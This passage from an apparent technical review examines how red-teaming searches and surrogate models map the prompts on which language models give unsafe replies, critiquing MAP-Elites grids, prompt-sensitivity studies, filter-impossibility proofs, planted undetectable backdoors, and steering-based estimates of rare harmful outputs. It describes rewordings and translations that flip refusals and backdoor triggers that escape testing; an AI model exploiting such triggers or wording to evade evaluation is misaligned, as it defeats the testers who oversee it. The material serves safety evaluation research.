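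The search made about 38 queries for every cell it filled in Llama-3-8B. Suppose a cell received 38 unrelated prompts, each with a 5% chance of failing. At least one would fail with probability 1 − 0.95³⁸, or 86%, so the map would probably mark the cell as failing even though 95% of such prompts are harmless. If each prompt had a 20% chance of failing, the cell would almost certainly be marked as failing. The two cells would look nearly the same on the map, although users would see failures four times as often in the second. Real searches spread their queries unevenly, and they build new prompts from the worst ones so far, which makes a failure even more likely.

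This also complicates the comparison of methods. Munshi and colleagues report that 64% of the cells MAP-Elites filled for GPT-OSS-20B were failures, compared with 18% for PAIR, and suggest that MAP-Elites is better at finding the informative regions. Part of the difference may come from the number of queries per cell. If both methods used the full 15,000 queries, MAP-Elites made about 66 per filled cell and PAIR about 38.

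Luck can inflate the scores as well. Standard MAP-Elites evaluates each candidate once. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) explains that a candidate with one lucky result can then keep its place ahead of better ones. For example, if every prompt in a cell has a true score of 0.4 and the scoring noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 38 scores will be about 0.61 on average, and the map would show a failure where none exists. In experiments with simulated robots, *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) re-evaluated the solutions MAP-Elites had kept and found that many had been lucky. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the original map "illusory" and compares it with a corrected one based on repeated evaluations.

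The worst prompt in each cell is useful to a developer who expects determined attackers, since an attacker needs only one prompt that fails. For ordinary use, the share of prompts that fail is more informative. *Two is Better Than One* (2023), a study of driving software, comes closer to measuring that share. It groups simulated roads by features such as the number of turns and the sharpest curve, runs DeepHyperion several times, and divides the number of failures in each cell by the number of tests there. However, each run seems to contribute only its worst road per cell, so the shares are probably still higher than the failure rate on typical roads.

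A tester could directly measure how often typical prompts fail by writing 20 new prompts for each filled cell without looking at any scores. For GPT-OSS-20B, this would take 4,540 queries, less than a third of the original budget. The standard error of each cell's failure rate would be at most 11 percentage points, small enough to distinguish cells where most prompts fail from cells where few do.

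### Empty cells and missing features

An empty cell does not show whether the model is safe on prompts with that cell's features. According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may stay empty because nothing with those features exists or because the search failed to find it. They define coverage as the share of fillable cells that the search filled. The percentages for the language models are instead shares of all 625 cells, and nobody knows how many of those can hold a prompt.

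At least 452 of the cells can be filled, because the search on GPT-5-Mini filled that many. Both features describe the prompt rather than the reply, so a prompt belongs in the same cell for any model. Running GPT-OSS-20B on the prompts stored for GPT-5-Mini would therefore have filled at least 225 of the 398 cells left empty for it. Munshi and colleagues take the low coverage as a hint that GPT-OSS-20B has a more complex landscape, but it seems to have more to do with the path of the search. A fair comparison of the three models would use one shared set of prompts.

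On present evidence, GPT-OSS-20B could have at least one failing prompt in anywhere from 23% to 100% of the grid's cells. The upper limit is 100% because even a filled cell with no observed failures may contain a failing prompt that the search didn't try.

The two axes also leave out most of what distinguishes one prompt from another. A request about fraud and one about weapons can share a cell if they are equally indirect and claim equal authority, and so can an English prompt and its German translation. A single subject on which the model often fails could therefore turn many cells red. The grid in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) combines five ways of manipulating a written chain of reasoning with five sizes of change, and the paper states that its coverage applies only to those 25 combinations, not to natural language as a whole. More features would help,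 but a third axis with 25 intervals would bring the grid of Munshi and colleagues to 15,625 cells, too many to fill with 15,000 queries.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* groups prompts by the similarity of their text instead of using a grid. This avoids choosing features in advance, but leaves no axes to show a developer what the prompts in a group have in common.

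Language models supply both the features and the scores, which adds another source of error. Each cell is 0.04 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so a small mistake in rating a prompt's indirectness puts it in the wrong cell. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that their two judges may be biased, and they call for human checks.

In a reported comparison, using an ordinary toxicity classifier as the scorer lowers the number of failing cells in Llama-3-8B from 370 to 288. However, the mean score falls to 78% of its original value in all three models. A drop this uniform looks more like an assumed discount than the result of three new searches, so the comparison is weak evidence for the judges' scores.

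### A ceiling of exactly 0.50

GPT-5-Mini has no failing cells because none of its scores is above 0.50. Munshi and colleagues attribute this to strong alignment, and the model clearly did better than the other two. But MAP-Elites, PAIR and TAP all reached the same maximum of 0.50 on GPT-5-Mini. GCG also stopped at 0.5 on GPT-OSS-20B, where the other four methods, even random prompts, reached 1.00 or close to it. This is suspicious because four searches would be unlikely to end at the same value if scores could fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

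The maximum score of exactly 0.5 seems more likely to come from the scoring formula than from disagreement between the two judges. The formula may give 0.5 to some common type of reply, perhaps one that discusses a harmful subject without helping. A score of 1 from one judge and 0 from the other would also average 0.5, but the same maximum later appeared with only one judge. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search on GPT-5-Mini on a much smaller scale, filling only 14 cells, with GPT-4.1 as the sole judge. Reading a few dozen of the replies that scored 0.5 would show which explanation is right.

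The answer matters because the map depends heavily on the threshold. Munshi and colleagues count only scores above 0.5 as failures, and they describe GPT-5-Mini's surface as a plateau at about 0.5. If scores of exactly 0.5 also counted, as in the definition of a failure region used so far, part of that model's map, and possibly most of it, would change from safe to failing.

With a threshold of 0.30, at least 85% of GPT-5-Mini's filled cells would count as failures. The stored scores average 0.472 and none exceeds 0.50, and if 15% of them were at or below 0.30, the average could be at most 0.470. Bhatt and colleagues used a threshold of 0.30 in their small repeat of the search, and half of the 14 cells scored above it. GPT-5-Mini is therefore either the safest of the three models or fails nearly everywhere, depending on whether a score between 0.3 and 0.5 represents anything harmful.

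### Can a filter remove the failures?

Munshi and colleagues also argue that no continuous filter on the input can remove such failure regions, and *The Defense Trilemma* contains the proof. A filter here is a program D that rewrites each prompt x as D(x) before the model receives it, and it is continuous if similar prompts get similar rewrites. Suppose the filter must leave every safe prompt unchanged. A gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one reaches the edge of the safe region at a prompt with a score of exactly λ. The filter changes nothing before that edge, so by continuity it must leave the prompt at the edge unchanged too. It therefore can't bring every score below λ.

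This is much weaker than the claim that a whole region survives. For example, suppose each prompt is described by one number x between 0 and 1, with score f(x) = x and threshold λ = 0.5. A filter that keeps x the same up to 0.5 and rewrites anything larger as 1 − x is continuous and leaves the safe prompts unchanged. It lowers a prompt's score from 0.7 to 0.3, and only x = 0.5 stays at the threshold.

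For a whole region to survive, the score has to rise faster beyond the edge than the filter can lower it. Bhatt and colleagues express this as

G > ℓ(K + 1),

where G is the steepness of the score at the edge, ℓ is the fastest rate at which the score changes between a prompt and its rewrite, and K is the most by which the filter can stretch the distance between two prompts. In the example all three are 1, so the condition fails. For Llama-3-8B, Bhatt and colleagues estimate G at about 5 and ℓ at about 1. With K set to 1, the condition holds, but these values belong to a hypothetical filter that nobody has built.

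Another result limits how far a filter can lower the scores near the unchanged edge point z:

f(D(x)) ≥ λ − L·K·d(x, z),

where L is the steepest slope of the score anywhere and d(x, z) is the distance from x to z. Munshi and colleagues report zero violations of such a bound, with L about 6.75 and K between 13 and 23. With λ = 0.5, the right-hand side reaches zero at a distance of 0.0057 for the smallest K and 0.0032 for the largest. Both distances are less than a sixth of the width of a cell. Beyond them, the bound only requires the score to be above some negative number, which is true of every score, so a test on the grid could hardly have found a violation.

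The share of failing cells that still failed after filtering is more informative. It ranged from 27.3% to 76.5%, so in the best case filtering fixed nearly three quarters of the failing cells, which would make it a useful but incomplete defence.

The tests in *The Defense Trilemma* have similar weaknesses. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, 400 evaluations filled 82 cells, of which 66 failed. The theorem correctly predicted that all 66 would still fail under a filter that does nothing, which is true by definition. A less trivial filter moved prompts almost parallel to the score's contour lines, so it could barely lower the score. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. However, this filter moved all 82 cells, and the theorem requires a filter to leave safe cells unchanged.

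Bhatt and colleagues also tried filters that could move an unsafe prompt a limited number of cells across the grid. With a limit of one cell, 55 cells stayed unsafe. That number fell to 29 with a limit of three, 3 with a limit of five, and 0 with a limit of eight. These filters are discontinuous, so the theorem doesn't rule out their success. But they existed only as moves on a stored map, and rewriting a real prompt to land eight cells away might change its meaning completely.

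The continuity assumption is doubtful. On the GPT-3.5 Turbo grid, the scores of two neighbouring cells differed by almost the full range from 0 to 1, giving a steepest slope of 23.6. The defences that developers would probably try first also need not be continuous. Bhatt and colleagues state that their theorems don't cover classifiers that block a prompt outright, checks on the model's output, or further training of the model. For a finite list of prompts, they prove only that a filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all the others safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter can do this by replacing every dangerous question about medicines with a request for the pharmacist's phone number.

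## Do similar prompts fail alike?

The theorem about filters assumes that small changes to a prompt change its score only gradually. A surrogate needs a statistical version of the same assumption, and the kernel sets its strength. Take two inputs with the same first guess, a prior standard deviation of s and a correlation of r. Before any test, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

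s√(2(1 − r)).

For the medicine chatbot, s was 0.125. Two questions about one length scale apart, with r = 0.6, should differ by about 0.11. Two wordings of the same question usually have almost the same embedding, so r might be 0.99, and their scores should differ by only about 0.02. If the first wording scores 0.2, a score of 0.9 for the second is practically impossible under this kernel, so one test also gives information about the prompts close to it.

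### Same meaning, different score

The best-known early evidence against this assumption came from changing the layout of prompts but not their wording. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, varying details such as capital letters, the spacing after "Passage:", and whether the options were labelled (A) and (B) or [I] and [II]. Each task was tested with ten equivalent layouts drawn at random. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. On GPT-3.5, with 320 layouts per task, the median was 6.4 and the largest 56. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning did not remove the gaps, and a layout that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

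Some of this variation probably came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions in 12 prompt templates. One scoring method, which Sclar and colleagues also used, compares the probabilities the model gives to each option. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

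However, the average can stay steady while many individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. The verdict changed at least once for 27% of the questions, and for nearly half of those from GPQA Diamond, the hardest set.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost under the worst change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

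| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. A language model wrote them, which may have made some questions clearer than the originals.

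Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of each model's results into two parts. One comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other from the same question getting different results in different versions. The second part made up more than a quarter of the variance for the two commercial models, and about half for most of the open ones. (They ran each version once, so this part includes any randomness in the replies.)

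The remaining share is roughly the correlation between the results of two random versions of the same question, which is the value a kernel should give for that pair. It is at most about 0.75 for the commercial models and about 0.5 for most open ones, far below the 0.99 that near-identical embeddings would suggest. One test is still informative at a correlation of 0.75. At that correlation, a model that fails 10% of the time overall would fail a second version of a question 78% of the time if it failed the first, and 2.5% of the time if it passed the first.

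### Has sensitivity fallen?

Averages over many prompts have become much steadier, though part of the improvement comes from better scoring. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that prompt sensitivity falls as models within a series get larger and when the prompt includes worked examples. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 dilemmas, such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour in from the rain first, and found no statistically reliable shift in the average choices of four models.

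Robustness on individual prompts has improved less. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reports that larger models are more robust but still fail many questions in one format that they can answer in another. Reasoning helps only a little. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss from three kinds of word-level change fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Earlier work found that no layout suits every model, and *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that this still holds for Sonnet 5 and recent versions of Gemini Flash.

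*AlienBench* (2026) shows how much rewording a single prompt can change its score. The prompt asks for a description of an alien creature, and judges score how unusual the creature is. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, was the most sensitive model in the study, averaging 5.16 on the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 on five rewordings. Each average covers replies to only one prompt, so the effect of wording could not average out across prompts.

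These studies use different tests, so they don't give a rate of decline. For failure maps, the large swings of 2023 are now less of a concern than questions whose answers flip between right and wrong while the average score stays the same.

### Refusals that depend on the wording

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of a harmful request affects the safety of the reply. Five models received 370 harmful requests in five versions each: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. A judge model labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer recent.

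No version was the most dangerous for every model, and the average unsafe rate stayed between 8% and 13%. But between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe reply in the original version and an unsafe one in at least one other. Zhou and colleagues ruled out chance by running the original requests five times on two of the models, with randomness set to a minimum. None of the 370 requests switched from a safe reply to an unsafe one. Changes in meaning also explain little of the effect. When they kept only the versions the judge considered faithful, the share of requests with at least one unsafe reply fell from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not change for two other models.

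The models were also inconsistent on harmless requests. For 6% to 18% of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, they answered the original version but refused another.

The same data contain strong evidence that similar prompts fail alike. The reported rates imply that GPT-4o-mini gave unsafe replies to 28 of the original English requests, and that 26 of those (93%) also got unsafe replies in Chinese. Of the 342 requests that got safe replies in English, 24 (7%) got unsafe replies in Chinese. Across all five models, a request that failed in any version failed in about 2.7 of the five versions on average. If the versions had failed independently, between 26% and 58% of the requests would have failed at least once, but only 12% to 28% did. Three of the four rewordings came from the same translation software, which probably made the versions more alike than rewordings by different people would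 be.

### Smooth on average, rough in detail

The earlier evidence of structure comes from comparing different questions, not different wordings of the same question. It includes the failures that models share, the failures that ProEval found with the help of embeddings, and the clusters of failing cells in the grid for GPT-OSS-20B. However, the grid for GPT-3.5 Turbo also had abrupt jumps.

Both kinds of evidence fit a simple model in which a prompt's score is the sum of two parts,

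f(x) = g(meaning of x) + w(wording of x).

Here g changes gradually from one subject to the next, while w can jump between any two wordings but averages out to zero. Suppose g accounts for 75% of the variance and w for 25%. The scores of two wordings of one question then have a correlation of 0.75, but the average scores of two separate sets of ten wordings have a correlation of 0.97. A study that compares averages will therefore find stable behaviour even though comparing single prompts would reveal many flips.

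The accuracy of a failure map depends on whether the surrogate treats w, the shift due to wording, as noise. Suppose the chatbot's average score for a certain question is 0.3, and the wording shifts it with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the shifts follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of wordings reach the threshold of 0.5, however precisely the tester knows the average. If a Gaussian process treats these shifts as measurement noise, its uncertainty about the score shrinks as tests accumulate, until it gives every wording a failure probability close to zero. But w isn't noise, because repeating a dangerous wording gives the same dangerous reply.

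The tester can correct this by adding a term to the kernel that applies only when two prompts are identical. The standard deviation for an untested wording then never falls below 0.1. The resulting map gives the share of wordings that fail for each question, but it can't predict which ones.

The reason wording matters so much is only partly clear. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) compared the internal representations of prompts with the same meaning in language models of up to 4 billion parameters. In an image classifier, representations of pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers, but in Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between same-meaning prompts grew from almost zero to about 70. This contrast is less sharp than it looks, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's representations to a common length but not those of the language models.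 When they forced the representations of two same-meaning prompts to coincide at one layer, the model became less sensitive to wording. Two prompts can be close together in the tester's embedding but far apart inside the target model, in which case the kernel measures the wrong distance.

### A failure behind a rare trigger

The model above assumes that wording shifts the score by modest amounts. Suppose instead that the chatbot approves any dose when a question contains one particular misspelling of a drug's name, and that one question in 10,000 contains it. The chance that none of 1,000 random test questions contains the misspelling is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

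The surrogate may then assign very high confidence to a wrong prediction. If all 1,000 tests scored about 0.1, it might also predict 0.1 for a question with the misspelling, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The threshold is eight standard deviations away, so the estimated probability of failure is less than one in a quadrillion. Without the smoothness assumption, 1,000 safe results show only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If a chatbot answered a million such questions, about 100 would contain the misspelling.

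A better query rule would not help. The straddle score of the misspelled question is 1.96 × 0.05 − 0.4, or about −0.30, so the search classes it as clearly safe. Scores also don't rise gradually towards the trigger, so they can't guide the search to it.

Someone can also plant a trigger on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. They proved two results about whether the client can detect this.

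The more general one applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that nobody can feasibly forge without the key. Under this assumption, no efficient program without the key can find any input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. (A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.) This holds even if the program can query both classifiers, whereas a tester usually has only one.

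The other result covers a client who can also inspect the weights and the training data. Its proof applies only to two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve, and the proof for the networks assumes that certain patterns hidden in random data are hard to find.

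In such a model, every safe input has a failing neighbour that no efficient query rule can find, so the model can pass every test even though similar inputs behave differently. A map made from queries therefore can't certify a model whose trainer the tester doesn't trust. But the theorems are about classifiers and a dishonest trainer. They don't show that current language models contain such backdoors, or that cruder backdoors would escape detection. Triggered inputs are also extremely rare in ordinary use, so they hardly affect the failure rate unless somebody uses the key.

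Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. A client could demand proof that the company ran the agreed training program with honest random numbers, but this doesn't help if the client also relies on the company to design the training. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the client knows the size of the secret changes that trigger it, but an attacker who knows about the noise can plan around it. Further training by the client may not remove the backdoor.

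### Repairs for a wrong kernel

A tester who doubts a kernel based on meaning can instead learn one from observed failures, as Bayesian red teaming and ProEval do in different ways. Such a kernel can capture that a child's age matters and politeness doesn't, or that two quite different questions tend to fail together. It can't predict a failure that no earlier model or test has shown. With open weights, a tester could also try distances between the target model's internal representations of prompts. Liu and Chu used such distances to build a bound on sensitivity, which correlated strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, but they did not use it to predict failures.

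Scores that jump suddenly need a different kind of surrogate. If the score leaps from 0.2 to 0.9, no input scores 0.5, so a method that searches for inputs exactly at a threshold of 0.5 can't find any. Betti and colleagues keep only the labels "above" and "below". They fit a boundary between the two groups with a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. The program then collects candidates along the current boundary and tests a well-spread batch of them.

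They compared the new method with a Gaussian process and the straddle rule on three simulators with jumps or very steep changes. One simulates a genetic switch with four parameters. Even with 250 tests, the Gaussian process did not reach an F1-score of 0.95 from any starting design, while the new method sometimes reached 0.99. Another simulates a ball rolling between two hollows. On that one, the Gaussian process did well with few tests but fell behind as the number of tests grew.

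This corrects the blurring at an edge the search has already found, but Betti and colleagues acknowledge that they see no clear reason why their method would discover a separate failing region. The method also assumes that a single surface separates failing inputs from safe ones. There is no such surface when rewording a prompt can change whether the model fails, unless the tester maps the share of wordings that fail instead of the result for each prompt.

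Zanette and colleagues address a search that a wrong prior has misled. Their query rule rates a candidate by the larger of two numbers,

max(expected growth of the reported region, γσ(x)),

where γ is a tiny positive constant. (The first number also includes a small technical correction.) Without the second number, a search whose prior already places every input above the threshold could keep testing the same few places forever. With it, each repeated test lowers σ(x) at that input until some neglected input has a higher rating. They proved that the search will test every point on a finite grid infinitely often if it never stops, even if the true function is nothing like a draw from the Gaussian process. In an experiment where the real noise was ten times what the program assumed, the rule clearly beat a version without the extra term.

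The guarantee is of little use within a real testing budget, because 1,000 tests on a grid of 10,000 points leave at least 9,000 untested. The surrogate also calculates σ(x) from the same wrong kernel, so if the length scale is too long, σ(x) is small around a hidden pocket of failures and the search reaches it late.

Held-out tests, like those suggested for ProEval, are the most direct check. If 500 random untested prompts each have a predicted failure probability of 2%, about ten should fail, and 25 failures would mean that the surrogate is overconfident. To check the kernel, the tester can reword several hundred tested questions and average the squared differences between the old and new scores. With s = 0.125 and r = 0.99, this average should be about 0.0003. If 7% of the pairs differed by 0.7 and the rest matched, the average would be 0.034, about 110 times the expected value.

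The tester can then shorten the length scale or add the wording term. Held-out prompts can still miss rare triggers, and another 1,000 random ones would again have a 0.90 probability of missing the misspelling. But they put an upper bound on the failure rate that doesn't depend on any kernel. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 random tests with no failures, and even those would not rule out a planted backdoor that ordinary questions never trigger.

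## Prompts that fail only sometimes, and the cost of measuring them

The misspelled drug name triggered a failure every time. Many other prompts fail only on some runs, because a language model usually samples each token at random from a probability distribution. The failure probability π(x) of a prompt x is the share of runs whose score reaches the threshold λ.

An average score can hide these failures. Suppose the medicine chatbot's replies to one question score 0.1 on 99 runs out of 100 and 0.9 on the other. The average is 0.108, far below the threshold of 0.5, yet one parent in a hundred gets a dangerous answer. The failure region therefore needs a limit c on the failure probability as well as a threshold on the score:

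{x : π(x) ≥ c}.

A failure region that included every prompt that could ever fail would be too large to be useful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, 10,000 times each. They also collected one reply per request by always choosing the most probable next token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with a harmful reply in 10,000 runs |
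| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right limit on a prompt's failure probability depends on how harmful a failure is and how often people will send the prompt. If people send it a million times a day, even a failure probability of one in a million means about one harmful reply a day.

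### What plain repetition costs

Suppose a tester wants to tell prompts that fail 0.5% of the time from prompts that fail 1% of the time. If each prompt is run 1,200 times, the first kind should fail about 6 times and the second about 12. The standard error of each count is about 3, so the expected counts differ by about two standard errors. Testing 1,000 prompts this way takes 1.2 million runs.

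Even then the map would contain many errors. If the tester puts a prompt in the region when it fails at least 9 times in 1,200 runs, about 15% of prompts with a 0.5% failure rate would be wrongly included, and about 15% of those with a 1% failure rate would be wrongly left out. The number of runs needed is also inversely proportional to the limit, so telling a 0.005% failure rate from a 0.01% one would take 120,000 runs for a single prompt.

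### Sampling from a less safe version

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by applying importance sampling to replies, whereas the runway study applied it to inputs. They compute a steering vector, the difference between the model's average internal activations on unsafe and on safe examples. Adding this vector to the model's activations as it runs makes harmful replies more common. To keep the replies close to those of the original model, they can blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or steer only the first few tokens and generate the rest with the original model.

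They then correct for the steering by giving each harmful reply the usual weight, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. On the 313 requests, estimates from 1,000 runs generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain runs, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This comparison left out requests with no failure in the 10,000 plain runs, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

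Each estimate applies to one exact wording of a prompt. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests, the failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. One request got harmful replies from Qwen2.5-7B in about 1 run in 5,000, while the worst of its 25 rewordings got them in 45% of runs. A surrogate for these probabilities should therefore work on a logarithmic scale, or with a hidden value like the one in the runway study, because the difference between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 5 million is too small to see on an ordinary scale.

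Angell and colleagues also combine the estimates to predict risk on new prompts. If F(c) is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most c, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds c is

1 − F(c)ⁿ.

If 1% of prompts exceed the limit, for example, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will exceed it is 63%. The quantity 1 − F(c) measures the size of the failure region under the chosen distribution of prompts, but not its location. In one test, estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. The split was random, so rewordings of the same request probably fell on both sides, and entirely new requests would be a harder test.

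### Amplify, locate, estimate

Developers often fine-tune a model to make a certain failure rarer, and the failure may then become too rare to measure. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use the fine-tuning itself to bring the failure back. One of their test prompts asks Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret tokens. The model fails if it writes a simple comparison whose running time can leak information about the tokens.

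1. Amplify. For each possible next token, take the difference between its log-probabilities in the base model and in the fine-tuned one, multiply it by a number α, and add it to the base model's log-probability. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the base model. Positive values exaggerate the difference and make the failure more common.
2. Locate. Generate replies at several values of α and measure, without judging them, how far they have drifted from the base model. Use this to choose a value α* at which failures are common but not yet close to 100%.
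3. Estimate. Judge 1,024 replies at α*. Let P* be the share that fail, and s the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the failing replies rise with α. The fine-tuned model's failure probability is then about P* exp(−(α* + 1)s).

For the secret tokens, α* was 4.5, and 124 of the 1,024 replies failed (12.1%). The estimate has to extrapolate over a distance of 5.5 from there to the fine-tuned model. It would be 3.2 in 100,000 with a slope of 1.5 and 1.4 in 100,000 with a slope of 1.65, so overestimating the slope by 10% would more than halve the estimate.

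Reichherzer and colleagues compared the method with direct measurement for 41 combinations of prompt and model, with failure probabilities down to about 1 in 100,000. Thirty-seven estimates were within a factor of three of the measured value. Among the longer programs, the two worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high.

Importance sampling was more accurate when the failure took a single form, as in the short expressions. It was very inaccurate on some longer programs because the amplified model rarely wrote the kinds of faulty code that the fine-tuned model did. One of its estimates was 1.3% of the measured value, while extrapolation from the same replies was only 31% too high.

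An error of up to a factor of three is too large to distinguish a failure probability of 0.5% from one of 1%. It may still be small enough for mapping the failure region, because failure probabilities can span many orders of magnitude across prompts. If the region includes prompts that fail more than 1 time in 10,000, a prompt estimated at 1 in 1,000 is probably inside it, and one estimated at 1 in 100,000 is probably outside.

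These are again estimates for one prompt at a time. The formulas also allow an average over many prompts, but the experiments used fixed prompts, a single 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code. On the short expressions, the method needed about 3,600 runs per case, most of which were not judged. Plain repetition needs only 1,200 runs for a limit near 1%. The method becomes worthwhile for much rarer failures.

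Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), come closer to estimating a region, because they sort prompts into two groups. They took harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row and predicted which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs. To do this, they blended the model with a version that no longer refuses, measured how often several blends complied, and extended the trend to the original model. This sorted the requests as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. Which group a request belongs to depends partly on chance, since a request with a true failure probability of exactly 1 in 100,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in that many runs. The result also covers only a fixed list of requests.

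Outside testers usually can't use these methods on a commercial model, because the methods require either the model's weights or the token probabilities of two related versions.

### Guaranteed bounds for one prompt

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, replace the single estimate with bounds on one prompt's failure probability. Their upper bound comes from plain sampling and the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for yes-or-no results. With no failures in n runs, its 95% upper bound is

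1 − 0.025^(1/n),

which is 0.37% for 1,000 runs. The lower bound in that case is zero, however many runs there are.

To get a better lower bound, they treat all possible replies as a tree that branches at every token. A reply's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. The program explores branches that seem likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of those that do. It can't explore the whole tree, but every harmful branch it finds is part of the true total, so the sum can never be too high. (This assumes that a reply that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows.)

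The bounds are valid but far apart. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per experiment, the lower bounds ranged from zero to about 1 in 750,000, and the upper bounds from 4% to 28%. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, the bounds would be too far apart to classify any of these prompts as inside or outside the region. The method is more useful for proving that a failure is possible and producing an example of it. In three of the four experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any word from a short list, which is a much cruder test than human judgment.

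### Choosing which prompts to repeat

A tester with thousands of prompts can run each one a few times, then run only the most suspicious ones many more times. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested this approach in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, using 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. They ran each prompt 5 times, then 150 times in a separate experiment.

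| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe replies, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe replies, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average, but they missed at least half of the prompts that failed in the longer experiment. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of failing at least once in 5 runs and a 78% chance in 150 runs.

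Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a classifier on the results of the 5 runs, using embeddings and simple features of the text, and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. For Qwen, the top 10% of this ranking contained 25.4% of the failures that only the longer experiment revealed, and for Gemma it contained 18.7%. Simply ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures did almost as well, so similar prompts do seem to have related failure probabilities.

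For Qwen, running every prompt 5 times and the top-ranked 10% another 150 times takes about 102,000 runs, or 12% of the 854,000 in the full experiment. This finds about 62% of the prompts that failed in that experiment. The first five runs alone find 49%, and choosing the 10% at random would raise that to about 54%. The ranking therefore adds about 8 percentage points, which is less than the headline figures suggest.

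The result is a ranked list of suspicious prompts, not an estimate of the full set of failing prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater say that the scores aren't calibrated probabilities and that a low score doesn't show that a prompt is safe.

### A budget for mapping an agent

So far, each run has meant one short reply. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. If a question about medicines has 50 tokens and the reply has 300, the 1.2 million runs for 1,000 prompts would cost about $11,000, not counting the cost of judging the replies. With MiniMax M2.7, the same runs would cost about $450.

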